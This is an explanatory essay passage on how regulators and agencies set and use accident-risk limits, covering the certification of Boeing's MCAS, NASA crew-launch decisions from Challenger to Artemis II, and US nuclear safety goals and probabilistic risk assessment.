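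Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. Boeing reasoned that pilots would notice the movement, counteract it at once and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume such an immediate response.

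Boeing tested this in a simulator by making the stabilizer move, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect the pilots.

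In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. It repeated the simulator evaluation and kept the "major" classification, but it did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures. Boeing told the FAA about this omission after the first crash, in a presentation that the House Transportation Committee later obtained. Boeing had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single activation. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

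Boeing had evidence against its assumption about pilots. FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds, but in the 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, yet the MAX's chief project engineer told the committee that he first learned of it in 2020. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, which Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the evidence about the test and the unrepeated analysis comes from Boeing's own records.

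The FAA's estimate after the first crash shows how much the classification mattered. It amounted to one crash per 28 million flight-hours, with one pilot in 100 failing to react properly. If nothing else stood between a malfunction and a crash, MCAS would misfire about once per 280,000 hours. The result depends on the class:

| If the class is | Limit per flight-hour | One misfire per 280,000 hours is |
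|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | Within the limit, at about a third of it |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | About 36 times too frequent |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | About 3,600 times too frequent |

A "catastrophic" classification would also have ruled out the design without any calculation, because one faulty sensor could trigger the malfunction. Boeing regarded trained pilots as the backup. But the FAA had approved Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, so most pilots had never heard of the system.

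### Between the two crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA decided that MCAS needed a permanent design change. On 27 November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks. When an FAA review board in Seattle considered the crash estimate on 11 December, the agency expected the fix by July. Boeing kept delivering the MAX, and the fleet grew by nearly 150 aircraft, about 60%, between the two crashes.

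The case for waiting was that the November directive had warned pilots and that, by the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was only a few percent. Dickson, by then the FAA's head, also told Congress in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the accident. But in written answers he acknowledged that it had known a faulty sensor made MCAS force the nose down.

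The estimate of a few percent assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would cope with the malfunction. By then, two crews had faced it, both in the same Lion Air aircraft. The first switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and landed safely, and the second crashed on the next flight. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but one failure in two gives little support to an assumed rate of one in 100.

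In February 2019 Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, described the Lion Air crash to two congressmen as a "one-off". That month an FAA office drafted a review of MCAS that found no breach of the regulations. On 10 March the Ethiopian Airlines crew became the third to face the malfunction. They appear to have used the cutout switches, as the November directive instructed, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. Flight data suggest that they later turned the electric motor back on, contrary to the directive, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the toll of the two crashes to 346.

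If only one crew in 100 failed to cope, the chance that at least two of these three would crash was about 1 in 3,400.

### What changed afterward

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event, and pilots had to train for it in a simulator. Congress passed a certification reform law the same year, and the FAA issued guidance in 2024 to carry out part of it. Under the guidance, manufacturers should document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond, consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. If pilots cannot reliably do what the analysis assumes, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

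The one-in-a-billion limit did not change. The FAA also still considers it infeasible to quantify pilot error, although in 2019 the NTSB argued that better methods for assessing pilots' responses probably existed and urged the agency to develop them. The 2024 rule on hidden failures would not have caught the original MCAS, because Boeing had not classified its misfiring as catastrophic.

### Where the fault lay

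The main fault in the certification of MCAS was the assumption that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the malfunction. This assumption raised the permitted probability of the malfunction by a factor of 10,000 and made a design that depended on one sensor look acceptable. Boeing's classification meant that nobody had to apply the one-in-a-billion limit, so even a limit of one in a trillion would have made no difference.

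The mistake went uncorrected partly because of who did the assessment. Manufacturers assess the safety of their own aircraft, and the FAA reviews and accepts their assessments. Boeing had a commercial interest in the result, and the FAA apparently never saw the 2012 simulator test. But moving the assessment to the FAA would probably not have been enough. The agency's guidance allowed the assumption about pilots, and Bahrami was still defending the reliance on pilots in December 2019, after both crashes. To catch the mistake, an independent assessor would have needed to see the test result and be willing to question the FAA's guidance.

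Keeping the MAX flying was a separate mistake, and Boeing's classification does not excuse it. By December 2018 the FAA had its own estimate of how often MCAS would cause a crash. Even with the optimistic assumption about pilots, that estimate was 36 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, and more than a third of the rate that British regulators had allowed for all of an aircraft's systems together. But the FAA applies the limit when it certifies a design, not to aircraft already carrying passengers.

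## How does NASA decide to launch a crew when the risk is around one in a few hundred?

NASA decides on each crewed launch separately, whereas airlines may fly an airliner for decades once the FAA has certified its design. NASA also accepts far more danger. Its contracts with Boeing and SpaceX for flights to the International Space Station limit the chance of losing a crew to 1 in 270 per mission, or 0.37%. An airline that made 1,000 flights a day at that risk would lose almost four aircraft daily.

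NASA can accept this risk partly because it launches so few people. At two missions a year, the chance of at least one fatal accident in a decade is about 7%. The astronauts are also volunteers, and Starr's work suggested that people accept much more risk when they choose it. The government also wants crews in space for research, exploration and national prestige, and doesn't have a much safer way to send them. Under its operating principles for commercial crews, NASA weighs a mission's danger against the consequences of not achieving its objectives, including the added risk of having to fly it again.

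The argument that astronauts consent to the risk works only if they know the odds. NASA's managers underestimated the risk of early Space Shuttle flights by a factor of about 10,000.

### The Shuttle's odds

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Two flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each ended with the deaths of all seven people on board. The official report on Challenger includes an appendix by the physicist Richard Feynman, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He wrote that engineers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose about one.

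Feynman compared these claims with experience. Of nearly 2,900 flights by solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two such rockets as boosters. The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of them in the second half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since an engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, the risk was about 1 in 500 per engine per flight.

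NASA later made its own estimate with hindsight. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, took a risk model built on 30 years of flights and applied it to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. The table uses the figures from a newspaper account of that work, which Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, reposted:

| Source of the figure | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
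|---|---|
| Managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers, before Challenger | About 1 in 100 |
| Hindsight, flights 1 to 9 | 1 in 9 |
| Hindsight, flights 10 to 25 | 1 in 10 |
| Hindsight, last flights | 1 in 90 |
| Actual record, all 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

Based on the hindsight figures, the chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger was only about 7%. Either NASA was lucky, or the model's risk estimate for the early Shuttle is somewhat too high.

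John Shannon, then the Shuttle program manager, said there had been "no way to know at the time", which is partly true. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) repeated the calculation without using what the two accidents had taught. They concluded that the actual risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown. But if the actual risk was 1 in 10, such an analysis would still have given about 1 in 50, 2,000 times the managers' figure. According to *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, NASA dropped risk analysis during the Apollo program because the results were too pessimistic, and then designed the Shuttle without it.

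Hamlin found that experience alone did not make the Shuttle much safer over its first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's insulating foam, to comply with a workplace safety directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80%. A piece of foam punctured Columbia's wing in 2003.

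### The Challenger launch decision

NASA approves a launch through a flight readiness review. For the Shuttle, the contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at NASA's centers reviewed those certificates, and then the program manager in Houston did. About two weeks before launch, the head of spaceflight chaired the final review. Forty-eight hours before launch, a mission management team took over, and it met the day before launch to settle any open problems.

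Challenger passed its review on 15 January 1986, and nobody raised a problem with the boosters. On earlier flights, hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and eroded some of them. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall center, had placed a formal constraint on launches because of this, then waived it six times in a row. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the most senior managers did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

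On 27 January forecasters predicted 26°F for the launch the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F, had the worst leakage, so Thiokol advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below that temperature. But the evidence was thin, since a booster launched at 75°F had also leaked, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked.

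George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation against launching, but said he would not launch against the company's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 successful missions. He said the rule might delay the launch until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Jerry Mason, Thiokol's senior manager in the discussion, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room had spoken in favor of launching.

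Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Reversing the burden of proof decided the outcome, because neither side had proof. Suppose the evidence had suggested a 20% chance that the seals would fail. That would be far too high to launch under the usual rule, but if the engineers had to prove that the seals would fail, NASA would launch, because the seals would probably hold. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that even on Challenger, five of the joints did not fail, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

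Hardy and Mulloy denied putting improper pressure on Thiokol. Hardy said the discussion was like many others before a flight, and Mulloy noted that Thiokol itself had asked for the break. They also believed that a second O-ring would seal the joint if the first one leaked. But the commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Even on Hardy and Mulloy's account, it is hard to justify launching that morning. Thiokol had at first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, so NASA could have launched in somewhat warmer weather by waiting a few hours.

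The people with authority to stop the launch never heard the argument. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, chose not to report it to more senior managers, and Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level. The commission noted that no one had invited a safety representative to the teleconference. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the temperature problem.

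Feynman also objected to how NASA had come to accept damaged seals, a pattern that the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the "normalization of deviance". In one case, a seal had eroded to a third of the depth at which a test seal failed, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the engineers had not designed the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

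Managers can still approve a flight after hearing serious objections. In 2006 Shuttle managers went ahead with a July launch of Discovery despite documented protests and a "probable/catastrophic" risk rating, which was technically a "no go" (Bergin 2006, *NASA balancing the risk matrix*). Discovery returned safely. By then managers could also consult risk calculations. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes how NASA first used these to compare upgrades and later included them in readiness reviews and decisions during flights.

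### Where 1 in 270 comes from

NASA took the 1-in-270 limit from Constellation, a canceled program to return astronauts to the Moon. It kept the figure so that commercial capsules would be as safe as Constellation's would have been, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures* (2015). The limit is a third of the Shuttle's final figure of 1 in 90. But after the Columbia accident, the head of NASA's astronaut office asked for no more than one fatal accident in 1,000 flights, according to Fox Business' *NASA's Latest Capsules Expected to Pose Greater Risks Transporting Astronauts*.

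The limit covers a 210-day mission and counts any accident that kills or seriously injures a crew member, according to SpaceNews. NASA also set limits for the most dangerous phases, so that a company could not offset a riskier re-entry with a very safe launch. Sources differ on these limits. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* gives 1 in 500 for launch and re-entry. If that covers both together, it leaves about 1 in 590 for the seven months in orbit. An explanation quoted by Boing Boing (2011) gives 1 in 500 for each phase. Those two limits add up to 1 in 250, a higher risk than the whole mission is allowed, so a capsule would have to do better than the limit in at least one phase.

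Engineers estimate a risk of 1 in 270 with probabilistic risk assessment, because a handful of test flights is too few to measure it. The method combines the failure rates of parts with the sequences of events that could lead to an accident. Much of the calculated risk comes from tiny meteoroids and orbital debris, which could damage a docked capsule's heat shield before the crew needs it for reentry. In May 2017 NASA's safety advisers said that neither Boeing nor SpaceX had yet met the 1 in 270 requirement, as *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reported. That November a NASA official expected both companies to meet it or come close.

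A calculated risk of 1 in 270 is more useful for finding weak points in a design than for telling astronauts their odds. If a new capsule's actual risk were five times the calculated risk, as the Shuttle's was, it would be 1 in 54. The factor can be smaller. Benjamin and colleagues estimated a factor of about three for the early Atlas rocket and found almost no difference between calculated and actual risk for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket.

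### Bringing Starliner back empty

Boeing's Starliner capsule launched its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. As it approached the space station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. Both earlier uncrewed test flights had also had thruster problems, and NASA had accepted the risk without fixing the underlying overheating. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked.

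NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts should ride home in Starliner. Engineers tested thrusters on the ground and in orbit over the summer but could not fully explain the failures. In September NASA brought the capsule back empty, and it landed safely in New Mexico. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Their stay, planned for eight to 14 days, had lasted about nine months.

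The spacecraft landed safely, but another thruster failed on the way down, this time in the crew module, and left only one backup for that direction of control. If that backup had also failed, any crew would have died, according to the NASA investigation described in The Space Review's *We failed them*. The safe landing is therefore not good evidence that NASA was too cautious. NASA also had another way to bring the crew home, so its caution led to months of delay and some embarrassment, but not the loss of the mission.

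The investigators were much more critical of how NASA made the decision. People described shouting in meetings, and some saw optimistic presentations by Boeing and NASA program staff as lobbying. Some also felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had felt much the same in 1986. NASA launched Challenger that year, but this time it decided not to bring the crew home on Starliner.

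The investigators traced part of the problem to NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews, which had made managers more willing to accept risk in Starliner. Having a second capsule does improve safety, as it did for Wilmore and Williams. When NASA released the findings in February 2026, it classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category, but did not estimate the risk the crew would have faced on the return. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes.

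### Flying Artemis II with a known defect

Artemis II was to send four astronauts around the Moon in the Orion capsule. On Artemis I, an earlier flight without a crew, Orion's heat shield shed chunks of charred material during re-entry. Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, said a crew would have been safe, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. But engineers had not predicted the damage, so NASA spent about two years investigating before it announced its findings in December 2024. It decided to keep the same shield and change the flight path slightly to protect the crew.

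Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent team that reviewed the investigation, called the heat shield "deviant" and said NASA would not want to give its astronauts one like it. But he believed NASA had the problem under control, KQ2 reported. Engineers had also tested the structure beneath the shield and concluded that it would protect the crew even if parts of the shield failed.

Like the case for launching Challenger, the case for flying relied on damaged hardware having survived earlier flights. This time, however, NASA had stopped to investigate, changed the flight because of what it found and let outsiders check the work. Feynman had objected that officials did not understand the O-ring damage they were accepting. NASA's decision was therefore reasonable if its engineers understood the heat shield as well as they believed. Waiting for a better shield would have been safer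 for the crew but would have meant a long delay.

KRDO noted that NASA gave no risk figure after the readiness review in March 2026, although it had published such figures in the Shuttle era. The crew launched on 1 April and returned safely. A safe return was 98% likely if the risk was 1 in 50 and 99.8% likely if it was 1 in 500, so the flight's success is almost no evidence of which figure was closer to the truth.

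## How do nuclear regulators use accident probabilities in licensing?

A US reactor's initial license lasts 40 years, and the people who live nearby did not volunteer for the risk, unlike astronauts, who accept danger for weeks or months. Regulators can learn little about a plant's risk from its record alone. A reactor with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of severe damage to its fuel has a 99.6% chance of running for 40 years without any, and a reactor ten times more dangerous still has a 96% chance. Regulators therefore calculate the risk from the probabilities of the failures that could lead to an accident.

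Until the 1970s, nuclear regulators had no method for using accident probabilities in licensing. The Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), chose severe hypothetical accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each one and required plants to protect the public even under those assumptions. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, calls this the "deterministic" approach. Nobody calculated how much risk remained. US licensing still depends heavily on deterministic rules, and regulators mostly use probabilities to check and adjust them.

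### From a power failure to a release

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) begins with events that can disrupt a running reactor, called initiating events. For each one, engineers draw an event tree that branches wherever a safety system could work or fail.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once every 20 years. The reactor shuts down automatically, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling. Two diesel generators should start and power the pumps. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can cool the core until its control batteries run down, and the crew has to restore power before then. In this invented example, both generators fail 1 time in 200, the steam-driven pump fails 1 time in 50, and the crew is too late 1 time in 20:

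| Generators | Steam-driven pump | Power back in time? | Result | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Not needed | Core safe | About 1 in 20 |
| Fail | Works | Yes | Core safe | 1 in 4,300 |
| Fail | Works | No | Core damage | 1 in 82,000 |
| Fail | Fails | Too late to matter | Core damage | 1 in 200,000 |

The last two rows add up to a core damage frequency from power failures of about 1 in 58,000 per year. If the containment, the strong sealed building around the reactor, fails early in one in ten of these accidents, the frequency of a large early release is about 1 in 580,000 per year.

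The failure rates come from operating records, tests and smaller diagrams called fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to its parts. If each of two generators fails 1 time in 20, and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 400. Adding another 1 in 400 for causes that disable both, such as contaminated fuel, gives the 1 in 200 used here. Shared causes therefore account for half the figure, and their probability is much harder to estimate than the failure rate of a single generator.

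A full assessment adds up the results of many such trees, covering events such as burst pipes, fires, floods and earthquakes. A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage, and a Level 2 PRA follows the radioactive material out of the plant. Level 3 adds weather, evacuation and medical effects to estimate deaths. It is the most uncertain level because every error in the first two carries over into it.

### The dispute over the first big study

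The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first to estimate accident probabilities for US commercial reactors. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared nuclear accidents with other disasters and concluded that accidents at 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people. The comparison counted early deaths but not later cancers, which could be far more numerous.

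Critics attacked the study's executive summary and the precision of the numbers. The NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the panel reported that the method was sound and valuable but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The panel could not tell whether the risk estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

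In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. Its event trees had therefore identified an important kind of accident, even though its total risk figure deserved little trust. The accident made probabilistic risk assessment more influential and led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to state publicly how much risk it would accept.

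### The safety goals of 1986

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, proposed trial goals in 1980. Each goal had an upper figure that a plant should not exceed and a lower figure to aim for, and the committee gave large accidents extra weight, using the exponent of 1.2 described earlier. The final policy of August 1986 had neither the paired figures nor the extra weight. The five commissioners who head the NRC decided that a plant's neighbors should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health". They also wanted the risk to society to be comparable to or lower than that of other practical ways to generate electricity.

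To measure this, the Commission set two numerical objectives, each limiting the added risk to 0.1% of a risk that people already face. The yearly figures are the ones that the NRC now uses for assessing new designs:

| Harm | People considered | Comparison | Added yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early death | Average person within 1 mile | All other accidents | 5×10^-7, or 1 in 2 million |
| Fatal cancer | Population within 10 miles | All other causes of cancer | 2×10^-6, or 1 in 500,000 |

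The figures imply that an American's yearly risk of death is about 1 in 2,000 from accidents and 1 in 500 from cancer. The Commission had earlier proposed a 50-mile radius for cancer, but reduced it to 10 miles because most of the significant exposure would occur within that distance.

Both objectives limit the average risk to individuals, so, like other limits on individual risk, they do not restrict how many people one accident could kill. The advisory committee pointed this out in 1985. The NRC addressed the problem separately by preferring thinly populated sites.

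Checking the health objectives directly requires a Level 3 PRA, so the NRC uses two stand-ins. The first is a core damage frequency of 10^-4 per reactor-year (1 in 10,000), which the Commission endorsed as a benchmark in 1990. The second, which NRC staff proposed in 1997, is a frequency of 10^-5 per reactor-year for a large early release, meaning one that escapes before people nearby have had time to evacuate. At that frequency, the goal for early deaths is met as long as a release kills no more than 5% of the people within a mile, because 10^-5 × 0.05 = 5×10^-7.

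The 1986 policy had also suggested a limit of one in a million for any "large release", but it didn't define the term. NRC staff spent years trying to define it. In 1993 they concluded that under any definition the limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop.

### Why they are goals

A plant can miss these targets and keep its license. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't define the term. The NRC decides case by case what protection is adequate, and presumes that a plant provides it if the plant complies with the regulations. If a new hazard is discovered, the NRC can require more than the regulations do, and the operator can't refuse measures needed for adequate protection because they are expensive.

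The goals instead help the NRC decide whether its regulations, taken together, make reactors safe enough, and when to stop adding requirements. Any improvement beyond adequate protection must substantially increase safety and justify its cost. Under the NRC's guidelines, a reduction in core damage frequency of at least 10^-4 is clearly substantial. If a plant's frequency is already below 10^-4, it cannot fall by that much, so the staff have to argue for further upgrades based on smaller gains.

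The Commission did not make the goals binding, mainly because of uncertainty. In 1990 it said that PRA results were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, even though the plants it had sampled did better than the health objectives. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) proposed adding the two stand-in targets to the policy and, as the Commission had requested, the words "not limits, but goals". The Commission rejected the whole revised statement, and the 1986 text still stands.

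A binding limit would be easier for the public to understand and for courts to enforce. But a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) has thousands of inputs, many of them based on judgment. An operator whose plant came out at 1.2×10^-4 could probably get the result below 10^-4 by making defensible changes to the calculation, without changing the plant. Keeping the number out of the license reduces that temptation, but it also means that people living near the plant are never told what level of risk is too high.

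### Changing a licensed plant

The NRC uses accident probabilities more directly when an operator wants to change a plant that already has a license, for example by keeping a generator out of service longer for repairs. Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes how it judges these requests. The change must comply with the regulations or come with a request for an exemption. It must also preserve defense in depth and safety margins, any increase in risk must be small, and the operator must monitor the results.

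Whether an increase in risk counts as small depends on the plant's existing risk. The NRC will generally consider a change that raises core damage frequency by less than 10^-6 a year. For an increase between 10^-6 and 10^-5, the plant's total core damage frequency must be below 10^-4. The agency does not normally accept increases above 10^-5. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. In a draft of the guide, the NRC (1997) explained that it would not normally permit further increases at plants already above 10^-4 for core damage or 10^-5 for large early releases.

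Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 4×10^-5, and allowing longer generator repairs would add 3×10^-6. The change qualifies if it meets the other conditions. But 20 such changes would bring the plant to 10^-4, so the NRC expects the decision process to track their combined effect. When an operator submits several changes together, it is not allowed to offset an increase in risk from a fairly common event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a decrease in risk from a rare one, such as an earthquake. This is sensible because earthquake risk is much less certain, so the claimed reduction might not be real.

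The NRC could have let operators remove every safeguard not needed for adequate protection. It chose to allow only small increases in risk because of uncertainty and because new safety problems keep emerging. It wants reactors to run at "a prudent margin above adequate protection".

### What defense in depth adds

Defense in depth means having several layers of protection, so the public stays safe if one of them fails. Designers try to prevent accidents, add systems to stop any that begin, and surround the reactor with a containment structure in case the core melts. Emergency planning and distance from towns protect people if the containment fails too.

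A PRA already gives credit for these layers, but requiring them separately helps protect against errors in the PRA. For example, two reactors could have the same estimated release frequency of 10^-6 per year, one with a core damage frequency of 10^-6 and no containment, and the other with a core damage frequency of 10^-5 and a containment that holds nine times out of ten. If the engineers overlooked a cause of core damage that occurs once in 1,000 years, the release frequency would rise to about 1 in 1,000 per year for the first reactor but only about 1 in 10,000 for the second.

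Advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted separate targets for preventing core damage and for containing it. In the 1990s the Commission accepted a target that, in new designs, the containment should fail in no more than a tenth of core damage accidents. The containment adds less protection if the cause of the core damage also weakens the containment, as happened at Fukushima. The NRC also asks operators not to rely too heavily on procedures in place of equipment.

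### Comparing the estimates with the record

If 100 reactors each run for 40 years at a core damage frequency of 10^-4 per year, the expected number of core damage accidents is 100 × 40 × 0.0001 = 0.4, and the chance of at least one is 33%. If all of them ran for 80 years, as some US operators now plan, the chance would be 55%. The chance of at least one large early release, at a frequency of 10^-5 per year, would be 4% over the first 40 years. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group that proposed the same core damage figure in 1981, said it wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across all reactors.

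By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At a rate of 10^-4 per reactor-year, one would expect 1.45 core damage accidents in that time, but there had been three well-known ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi. At Chernobyl in 1986, a Soviet reactor exploded during a test, and about 30 workers and firefighters died within months. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, an earthquake on 11 March 2011 cut off outside power and a tsunami flooded the generators and most of the batteries, causing three reactors to melt down.

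Critics count five melted reactors and get a rate of 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year, more than three times the target of 10^-4. If the true rate were 10^-4 and reactors failed independently, the chance of at least five melting would be under 2%. But the three Fukushima reactors failed from one cause. Counting them as one accident leaves three accidents, a rate of 1 in 4,800. The chance of at least three accidents at a true rate of 10^-4 is 18%, so the record does not rule out that rate. The total also depends on which accidents are included, since fuel also partly melted at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

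Defenders of the estimates reply that the historical average doesn't describe any actual reactor. Chernobyl's design became unstable at low power and had no full containment, and no Western regulator would have licensed it. Engineers also improved other plants after each accident. No power reactor has suffered a core melt in the roughly 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima. The chance of going that long without one is 55% if the rate is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and about 13% if it is 1 in 2,900, so the record is modest evidence for the lower rate.

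That reply is fair for Chernobyl but much weaker for Fukushima. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 meters. In 2008 its engineers calculated that one might reach 15.7 meters, and the company asked for more study instead of building defenses. The wave that came was about 14 meters high. In the invented event tree above, a flood like that would disable both the generators and the batteries, making core damage almost certain. If it came once in 1,000 years, it would contribute 58 times as much risk as all the power failures in the tree. The total in a PRA can be far too low even when the multiplication is correct, because analysts left out a flood or assumed it was too rare to matter.

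Fukushima also exposed a gap in the US safety goals. More than 150,000 people left their homes, over 2,000 died from the effects of evacuation and displacement, and some towns stayed empty for years. The accident might still look tolerable under the objective for early deaths, because the radiation killed nobody quickly. NRC staff had noted in 1997, with Chernobyl in mind, that no goal covered contaminated land. After Fukushima they gave the Commission the option of developing a policy on property damage, but in 2013 it chose only to update its cost-benefit guidance.

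### Japan and other countries

Many countries use similar targets, but the targets' legal force varies. Canada and Finland expect new reactors to have a core damage frequency below 10^-5 per year, ten times stricter than the US benchmark. Dutch law limits a neighbor's risk of death to one in a million per year. Britain combines numerical targets with a legal duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). France has traditionally relied on deterministic rules and used PRA as a supplement.

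Before the Fukushima accident, Japan had discussed safety goals, including a core damage frequency of 10^-4 per reactor-year, but had not required operators to assess tsunamis probabilistically. In 2013, its new Nuclear Regulation Authority added a target that a release of more than 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137, about a hundredth of the amount released at Fukushima, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. This target addresses land contamination much better than a goal based on early deaths does.

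Individual decisions in Japan still depend mainly on whether an operator can rule out a particular hazard. In November 2024 the authority rejected the Tsuruga 2 reactor because the operator could not show that there was no active fault beneath it. Courts have disagreed about how far to take this reasoning. In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court stopped the Ikata 3 reactor because nobody could show that a giant eruption of Mount Aso, about 130 kilometers away, was sufficiently unlikely. Aso's last eruption on that scale was about 90,000 years ago. The same court lifted the order in September 2018, finding no good evidence that such an eruption would happen while the plant was running and reasoning that society generally accepts the risk.

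The first Ikata ruling is hard to defend as a general rule. An eruption that large would devastate much of Kyushu whether or not the reactor was running, and requiring operators to rule out every event that rare would close most industrial plants. Still, TEPCO had also regarded a giant tsunami as too speculative to act on. A probability estimate with a stated uncertainty would have helped in both cases, because "possible" describes both a tsunami expected once in 1,000 years and an eruption expected once in 100,000.

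### The US licensing changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and finish within 18 months. The agency was already working on a separate reform that Congress had requested in 2019. The resulting rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), usually called Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Developers can choose it instead of the older rules, which the NRC wrote for large water-cooled reactors.

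Part 53 requires applicants to present "comprehensive risk metrics" that meet objectives acceptable to the NRC. Risk estimates had informed NRC decisions for decades without being a formal requirement, as the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explained while the rule was still a proposal. The text in eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (2026) gives no numerical values for the objectives. The NRC accepts the 1986 health objectives, and applicants may propose others.

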